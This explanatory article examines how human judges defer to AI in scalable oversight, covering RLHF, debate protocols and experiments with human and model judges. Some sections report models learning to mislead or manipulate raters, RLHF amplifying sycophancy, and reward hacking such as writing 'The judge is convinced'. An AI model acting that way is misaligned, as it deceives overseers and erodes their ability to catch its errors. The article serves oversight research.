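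In the lawsuit over the brain bleed, the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can be disastrous when there is bleeding. Suppose instead that the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist thinks there is only a 30% chance it is right. If missing a bleed and reporting a false one would be equally harmful, she should overrule the flag so that the patient can have the drug. With a *d* of 10%, however, she protects herself by reporting a bleed. If the flag is false, the patient's stroke goes untreated, and the record shows that she agreed with the AI. None of these experiments measured *d* for a false alarm, but Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror studies, says in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists face pressure not to disagree with AI, and that patients experience anxiety and extra tests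 as a result.

The pressure to defer is weaker when the AI finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed. Deferring would give her little protection, since half the jurors still sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed. Reporting her suspicion would usually be safer for her.

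## What do scalable oversight methods assume about the human judge?

When developers use scalable oversight to train a model, the human judge's verdict becomes a reward. A judge who defers to a confident AI can therefore do more damage than a radiologist who accepts one wrong mark, because training may teach the model to repeat whatever persuaded the judge.

### What the human does

The simplest method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings. People compare or score several answers to the same question, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method assumes that the rater can recognize a correct answer, even if she can't do the task herself. She usually sees the AI's answer, and any argument for it, before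 working out her own.

An AI critic can help the human judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to comment on faults in ChatGPT's code. Some contractors started from the critic's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The critic found more planted bugs than contractors did alone, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. A judge with this help must recognize the invented bugs and keep looking for real ones that the critic missed. The contractors often kept or deleted comments but added their own less often. The judge also sees both the AI's answer and the AI criticism before deciding. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict with its reasons.

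Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method in which two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one wins. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to assess only this claim about passports, rather than everything that could be said about both places.

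Code review could work the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI writing a large change and another criticizing it, until they disagree only about which version of a library the code uses. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the change.

Debate rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge must get the final claim right and be willing to change her mind. In Irving and colleagues' example, she may feel sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, and they don't end the debate just because she feels sure. Both sides make confident claims, so she can't simply defer to "the AI", but she can side with whichever AI sounds more certain. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in persuading her. In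 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's argument about it, so she may already have accepted the answer when she reads the objection.

Other methods break a task into parts small enough to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes two of them. Iterated amplification combines answers to easy subquestions into an answer to a hard one, and factored evaluation shows each judge a single step of an argument. Each judge sees the AI's claim about her step and must judge it correctly without knowing the rest of the argument. If judges wrongly reject 2% of sound steps, an argument with 50 sound steps has only a 36% chance of passing. If one step is false, a judge who defers to the AI on that step alone lets the whole argument through.

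In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) point out that existing methods assume a person can give a clear and correct judgment on every part of a task. They expect some parts of safety research to remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But someone must also combine the parts, and ten studies suggesting that an AI is safe are much weaker evidence if they all share one doubtful assumption.

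### A human who is wrong on a small share of questions

Mathematical models of debate usually treat the human judge as an oracle, which takes in a question and returns an answer. Zhang and colleagues note that the proofs define the correct answer as the one she gives. The proofs can show that a debate reaches the verdict she would have reached by examining every branch of the argument, but not that this verdict is true.

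Hilton and Irving (2025), writing for UK AISI in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, allow her to be wrong. They describe the human as a random function:

H: X → ΔY

*X* is the set of possible questions, *Y* the set of possible answers, and Δ*Y* the set of probability distributions over those answers. The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions. Asking enough questions can average out this randomness, but not a tendency to give the same wrong answer every time. Hilton and Irving limit such errors with an assumption:

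chance that H(x) is wrong, for a question x drawn from μ ≤ ε

Here μ describes how often each question comes up. If ε is 2%, the human is wrong on at most 2% of questions drawn from μ, but nobody knows which ones.

They then change the rules of debate so that the verdict doesn't depend on where the errors are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. When the human answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob can replace her answer with any answer he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument would also survive the human's real errors, because Bob could have chosen the questions the human gets wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such a robust argument exists. The set is too large for Bob to write out, so Hilton and Irving suggest asking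 a frozen copy of him about each question and resetting the copy every time.

The rule may give Bob too much power. One reader of the post objected that any single claim might depend on only a tiny fraction of the questions. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 2%, Bob can rewrite 20,000 answers. A true claim that depends on 300 answers could never win if Bob chose which answers to rewrite after hearing the claim.

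Choosing ε is also difficult. One suggestion in the discussion under the post was to compare people's answers with those of larger expert teams who take more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This second method would fit ε to the developer's needs, whether or not people's error rate is that low.

The choice of μ is a deeper unsolved problem. It could describe the questions that people normally face, or the questions that reach the human once training has made the debaters good at winning. Even if people are wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions, trained debaters might steer nearly every debate into that 2%. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

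### When the error rate depends on the AI

Deference adds a further difficulty, because the judge's answer then depends on what the AI says as well as on the question. Suppose she errs on 2% of questions when working alone. When an AI confidently asserts something false, she gives way in a third of the cases she would otherwise have got right, close to the three in ten found among doctors. If the AI makes confident false claims on a share *w* of the questions, unrelated to her own errors, then

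error rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × w × 1/3

| Questions with a confident false claim | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 34.7% |

The formula ignores errors that the AI corrects. Including them would lower these figures by at most two percentage points. A researcher who tested this judge without an AI would report an error rate of 2%, but the judge's actual rate could be anywhere up to 34.7%. In a debate, every disputed claim has a false side, which makes the bottom row more plausible than it looks, although a debate judge also hears the true side.

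The theory can account for deference by treating the AI's words as part of the question. "Is this function safe?" and "Is this function safe, given this confident argument that it is?" would then be two questions with different error rates. But the AI would be writing part of each question, so μ would change as developers trained the AI.

The one-third is also an average. Out of 1,000 questions, the judge might be wrong on 20 on her own, always give way to the model on 327, and never give way on the other 653. If a model learned to make false claims only on the first two groups, 347 questions in total, she would approve every false claim it made.

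### How training rewards what raters approve

If raters approve confident wrong answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes them more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of RLHF in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(β × difference in reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer to some question 5% of the time and the right answer otherwise, and the wrong answer earns one point more. With β = 1, training raises the wrong answer's share to 12.5%, and with β = 3, to 51%.

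Shapira and colleagues focus mainly on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, but the formula applies to any behavior that earns more reward. The same training could teach a model to agree with raters who hold firm views and to contradict them only when a confident contradiction wins approval.

Raters' random mistakes should do much less harm, and UK AISI's 2025 outline of a safety case for debate relies on such mistakes canceling out during training. Experiments with automatic checkers partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. But another model's performance collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions.

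In theory, training should still improve a model when the checker makes random errors, as long as the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones. The judge in the example would approve about 98% of right answers and 35% of confident wrong ones, so if she deferred at random, training should still work, but more slowly.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic using checkers with deliberate flaws. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write what looked like computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Another checker accepted answers that were nearly right. By about the fiftieth training step, it was approving almost every wrong answer the models gave, and they stopped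 improving. A checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, and training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

A human rater would soon notice arbitrary numbers, but one who tends to approve answers that sound certain has a flaw of the same general kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training could exploit human raters. In the study, 45 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models had undergone RLHF, although the work was hardly more often correct. They also approved wrong answers about 24 points more often on the stories and 18 points more often on the programs.

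*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in that experiment. The reward model never received the stories, and the model in training received extracts so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

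The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They could be more relevant to questions that raters can't check, since a reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. Even this is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and cut the stories again, it learned little but did not become less accurate.

A separate experiment suggests that models can learn during training to exploit a few vulnerable judges even when most are sound. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Someone who inspected a few typical conversations would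 probably not have noticed the manipulation.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe. Even if no agent tries to deceive anyone, training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes 80 of the errors they catch and none of the others, 20 errors remain, and reviewers catch 10. The catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before and don't defer to the agent. If reviewers also defer to confident claims, the errors they miss will include those the agent presents most convincingly.

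Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are still fairly easy to catch. They expect this to change as tasks get harder, partly because AI agents make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed, but in safety research a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is plausible, but they predict where errors will gather without measuring how fast this happens.

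### Were these methods designed for imperfect judges?

Supporters can reply that these methods exist because human judges are fallible. Irving and colleagues proposed debate to help people judge answers whose flaws are too subtle to find unaided, and newer versions of debate reject arguments that a few human errors could overturn.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example in which an AI defends a claim by counting the published papers that support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the AI needs a majority. If it says that 50 support the claim, one misjudged paper could reverse the result, so its opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive and win. If it says that 66 support the claim when fewer than 50 do, it must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Checking one of the 66 at random then has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false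 statement.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describe two other protocols, which need no opposing AI. Both consider conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the human answers behind them changed. An AI that defends a false conclusion must misstate more than that share of the answers, so a person can catch it by spot-checking.

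If an AI misstates 5% of its answers, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including a misstated one. A judge who deferred to the AI on a random third of the misstated answers would need about 90 checks for the same chance of noticing one, so the method would still work. But if the AI misstated only answers that she would always accept, she would not notice any of them, however many answers she checked.

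Chen and colleagues also suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If three people each gave way a third of the time, independently, the majority would give way in 26% of cases. If the same arguments persuaded all three, the rate would stay at 33%.

In principle, a better defense is for the human to answer before seeing the AI's answer, since these protocols only compare the two. This is harder when the AI also chooses and presents the evidence.

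Zhang and colleagues allow for people who make mistakes while checking, but their guarantee requires a limit on those mistakes that holds whatever the AI says. Such a limit is plausible when a person is comparing two entries in a conference schedule, but much less so when they are deciding whether an argument is convincing. The reply therefore works for human errors that are rare or random, and for checks that a person can do without taking the AI's word. It doesn't cover a judge whose mistakes the AI can learn to cause.

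UK AISI researchers expect reliable human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of a safety case for debate, and they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda still lists as an open question whether raters tend to ignore help from AI assistants or follow it too closely.

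## How well have human judges done in tests of scalable oversight?

In a 2022 experiment, people who chatted with an AI model answered hard questions more accurately than either they or the model did alone. But in later experiments, when the model chose its own answers and was usually right, human judges did no better than someone who accepted every answer. The judges did better when two AIs argued opposite sides than when a single AI argued for a side researchers had assigned it.

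### Chatting with an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts, and use the experts or an answer key to check how well the participants did. Here, participants answered 100 exam questions on specialist subjects, or 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words that they could consult for only five minutes. With the model's help, they were about ten percentage points more accurate than the model alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without help.

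Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group because they performed too well. The person excluded from the exam group scored 84% without the model, while the other four averaged 57%. Excluding them makes sense because the design requires people who know less than the model, but the result is then based on only eight people.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest that much of the gain on the exam questions may come from participants following a simple rule of answering when they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and the gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 and 5.8). If cross-examining the model had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to have led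 to right answers more often. But people probably ask more about harder questions, so this pattern doesn't prove that questioning was useless. The pattern was also absent from the story questions, where the rule doesn't explain the gain.

The rule can work well without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, so she gets 55% right alone. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she follows the rule, keeping the answers she knows and deferring to the model on the rest, she gets 82% right without assessing any of the model's answers. Now suppose the model is still right 70% of the time overall, but correctly answers every question she knows. All its errors then fall on questions where she defers, so she gets 70% right, the same as the model alone.

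### Two harder tests

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants would know anything about. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated how likely each option was to be right, questioned a version of GPT-3.5, then gave new probabilities. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and gave each participant three that it got right and one that it got wrong. Participants knew only that the model was usually right. Before questioning the model, half of them also read two arguments it had written, one for each option.

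Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% afterward. They would have scored 75% by always giving the model's original answer. Participants who read both arguments scored 73%, and those who read neither scored 69%.

Participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the other questions. But the 38% overstates how well they spotted errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, about one in five of the model's errors, in which they drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them. The errors would have been harder to catch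 if the model's wrong answers had been consistent.

Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong. If it made no difference on the questions the model got right, the four-point gap in overall accuracy would mean a gap of about 16 points on the ones it got wrong. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they found no significant benefit across all questions. Participants who read both arguments also moved less toward the model's answer in general, which made their stated probabilities slightly less accurate because the model was usually right.

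The second study gave people much more time and let them search the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it without AI. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, but participants again knew only that it was usually right. Half of the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

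The guidance did not help, as people who received it got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts thought only about 40% of the guiding questions would point a layperson in a useful direction. Participants did about 16 hours of research (48 questions at 20 minutes each) and still scored slightly lower than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose on average after their research, even when the answers were wrong and even among people who earned $15 for every correct answer. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms that GPT-4 translated three Lojban words correctly may become surer of its translation of a fourth.

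The web pages may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether people who never saw GPT-4's answers tended to make the same errors. Ten people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%, but ten is too few to settle this. Their scores varied far more than those of people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance (a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4). The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled both strong and weak researchers toward its score of 75%.

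### Does it beat plain deference?

Almost any accurate model will appear to make oversight work if researchers compare people who have an AI's help only with people who don't. In the first Recchia study, participants gained 16 percentage points, but they would have gained 20 by copying the model's answers. Copying takes almost no time, so an oversight method needs to produce more right answers than copying does, or catch enough errors to make up for the right answers it loses.

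The participants may have met the second condition. Compared with copying, they corrected 72 wrong answers and rejected about 100 right ones, so their judgment was worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one. But the 72 corrections include 20 in which the model had supported the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than hearing a modern frontier model defend its own answer. The 2026 version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that null results for a few simple methods are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

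Deference can also start before the judge has seen an answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it is aligned. She can guess what the model will say, and its accuracy on other subjects may incline her to believe it.

### One adviser or two debaters

In most debate experiments, the control group instead hears a single adviser, whom researchers assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Someone who always deferred to the adviser would score 50%, so these experiments test whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood, not whether debate works better than advice from an AI that is usually right.

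Early experiments used models that are now obsolete, or people in the AI's place. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people at New York University, including 12 from its debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. They could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser. When those advisers argued for the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time.

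When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer.

Judges did somewhat worse with skilled human advisers than with GPT-4, although the difference could be due to chance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used language models as judges, found more clearly that judges became less accurate as researchers made single advisers more persuasive. This happened because advisers defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. More persuasive debaters, by contrast, made the judges more accurate.

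*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which also used language models as judges, let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. Judges did slightly better with the adviser than with debate when it chose the correct answer, but much worse when it chose a wrong one. Which format gives more right answers therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Two newer studies recorded people's answers before and after they heard the AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptics. They questioned either one GPT-4o adviser or two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser.

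When the single adviser wrongly contradicted a correct answer, people abandoned their answer in 51% of 140 cases. This is well above the three in ten found among doctors, but the participants here were lay people, and the AI could answer their objections. People with mainstream views abandoned correct answers more often (61%) than skeptics (39%). When the adviser correctly contradicted a wrong answer, people switched in 75% of 83 cases.

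Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants judged statements about scientific and technical developments such as exoplanets and supersonic flight. Each person heard one debate or questioned one adviser. The table covers the 92 people who heard a debate and were then asked about the same statements, the 80 who questioned an adviser, and the participants with mainstream views in the COVID-19 study.

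| Study and format | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 13% | 43% | 71% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 44% | 41% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% | 58% |

In both studies, debate helped mainly by keeping people from giving up right answers, perhaps because a debate always includes someone defending the right answer. People corrected wrong answers about as often with a single adviser as with a debate. The single adviser agreed with people's first answers in many sessions, so the rates for that format understate how often people give way when an adviser contradicts them.

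The Carro study is weaker evidence for debate than the improvement it found suggests. People in the debate group started at 41% accuracy and those with an adviser at 51%, so the debate group had more room to improve. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The rules may also have made some falsehoods easy to refute. In one debate, the AI on the false side had to argue that nobody had achieved reliable supersonic passenger flight, while its opponent could point to Concorde.

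People who heard a debate were right only 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the same questions correctly without a debate. Anyone who accepted its answers would have done far better than the human judges, provided it was trying to answer truthfully, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of three people who had seen the same debate. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65% of the time. In a separate group, discussing the debate with other people made participants more confident but no more accurate.

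### Were the judges right to be confident?

Debate usually left people better calibrated than a single adviser did. In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is worse than the baseline.

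In the Carro study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with one adviser, although accuracy did not improve. With debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68, and confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy. In a larger sample of people who had heard debates, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of 75 or higher.

Judges can still be overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment with human debaters, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be an easy remedy. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found.

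### Checking a critic or taking its word

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines why debate helps in some cases and not others. Its experiments, also reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used only language models as judges. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In debates, a second copy of that model assessed the answer and argued that it was right or wrong. A weaker model then gave the verdict. The researchers compared five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

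Debate scored 14 to 16 points higher than one-sided defense on three pairs and almost the same on the other two. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The gains appeared when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

In one success, a program had to build a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total, *s*. The program rejected a request only when *s* was less than *n*, and the judge initially accepted the program after trying the supplied examples. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge then checked a case with three points and a requested total of three, saw that the minimum was five, and rejected the program.

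In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. It had produced what looked like a table of checks, but one row relied on a special rule for zero that was not in the code.

Adding a critic could reduce checking. One of the judges that did not benefit had verified the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the defense, but in 31% when it heard a debate. It is not known whether people also check less when a critic joins in. But a programmer who rejects code only because the critic sounded expert is still deferring to an AI, in this case the critic.

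Further rebuttals barely changed the verdicts of the judges that benefited, which suggests that one good objection may be enough when a judge is labeling finished answers. Extra rebuttals may matter more during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with a language model as judge and found that an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than it helped a normal judge. With no critic, the model in training learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced".

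### Missing experts and stronger models

Almost none of the human judges were experts on the questions they judged. The second Recchia study included a few people with professional experience in medicine or law, and they did not do significantly better. But the analysis pooled all 48 questions, so it can't show whether doctors judged the surgery questions better than lawyers did.

The studies also provide little evidence about months of work with the same system. Carro's participants heard one debate each. Michael's participants judged many, but they learned the right answer after each one, which an overseer of a very capable AI often would not. The freelancers answered 48 questions without any exchange with GPT-4, so it could not respond to what they found.

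Most of the human experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and even Claude Opus 4.5 is well behind current models. The researchers told these models to argue a side or asked them for an answer. None of the models had been trained to mislead their judges, so the results may overstate how well people would judge a system that had learned which false arguments people accept.

Finally, these experiments mostly measure whether the judge's verdict was right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge can reject a flawed solution without identifying what is wrong with it. They assembled problems and solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, many with experts' notes on the specific errors. Researchers could use these notes to check whether a judge who rejected a faulty program had found the bug or had objected to a correct line.

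## What helps reviewers keep a correct judgment?

A reviewer can catch more of an AI's errors by rejecting more of its answers, but she will then reject more correct ones too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode its correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and its wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. A useful safeguard has to widen the gap between the two rejection rates, or at least lead reviewers to reject few correct answers for each error they catch.

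### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* reports the most detailed test of how to help human raters. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot was factually accurate. A typical sentence stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Specially trained raters had already established the correct answers.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

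The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They compared ten groups of raters. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's output.

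| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is derived from other figures and does not appear in the paper's text. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score did much worse than raters who worked alone. Showing raters only search results and quotations gave them no verdict to copy. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, although its lead over a verdict with reasoning could be due to chance. Showing two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference, perhaps because raters ignored so much text.

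When the AI was right, raters who saw only evidence gave wrong answers more often (21%) than those who also saw its reasoning and verdict (14%). At the rates in the table, evidence alone produces more correct answers only if the AI is wrong on more than about a quarter of the cases. It was wrong on 39.5% of these sentences because the researchers had selected ones on which it was uncertain. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a team would probably get more correct answers by showing the verdict, but its reviewers would also miss more of the AI's errors.

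Raters relied too much on the AI even though the screen warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% right. The bonus improved unaided raters' performance on the sentences the AI got wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

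The researchers next collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. The evidence may not explain all of this increase. The earlier figure used ratings from a previous round, and the researchers acknowledge that practice between rounds may have improved the later result.

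Practice clearly helped in the last round. Unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, though some of that gain could have come from weaker raters dropping out. Sending them the hard sentences gave 90.3% accuracy overall, without any help from the AI. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than those who worked alone. None of the rounds tested experts, but this result suggests that skilled reviewers may gain less from such help than beginners, or even do worse with it.

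Sending only low-confidence cases to people also limits how many errors they can catch. The AI made about 236 errors on the full set, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people saw. Nobody checked the other 125 because the AI was more confident in those answers, so even perfect raters could have caught only 47% of the errors. The method improves accuracy when confidence is a good guide to correctness, but it doesn't protect against confident errors.

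Another fact-checking experiment suggests that people use evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave each of 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with the source documents one click away. Participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the AI also gave an explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other websites, and people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time.

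The AI still selects which evidence to show, and it could leave out a document that refutes its answer. DeepMind's raters had some protection because they could search the web themselves. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the AI selected could reach the same wrong answer as the AI, even without seeing that answer.

### Warnings about individual answers

A 2026 trial with 72 physicians added two cues to an AI's answers about how far to trust them. One was the model's general accuracy, and the other was a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points better. The accuracy figure helps physicians decide how much to trust the model on average, while a red or yellow rating marks the answers to examine closely. Physicians saw both cues together, so the gain can't be credited to either one. The average score also doesn't show whether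 the ratings led physicians to reject some correct answers.

Other language models produced the ratings, so the ratings can alert a physician to a mistake only if those models don't make the same one. If they do, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which may make the answer more convincing.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and physicians catch 50 of them without lights. With lights, they catch 80% of the errors marked red and 20% of those marked green. The table shows how the number they catch depends on how many errors the rating models share.

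| Errors the rating models share | Marked red and caught | Marked green and caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| 30 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 70 | 24 | 14 | 38 |

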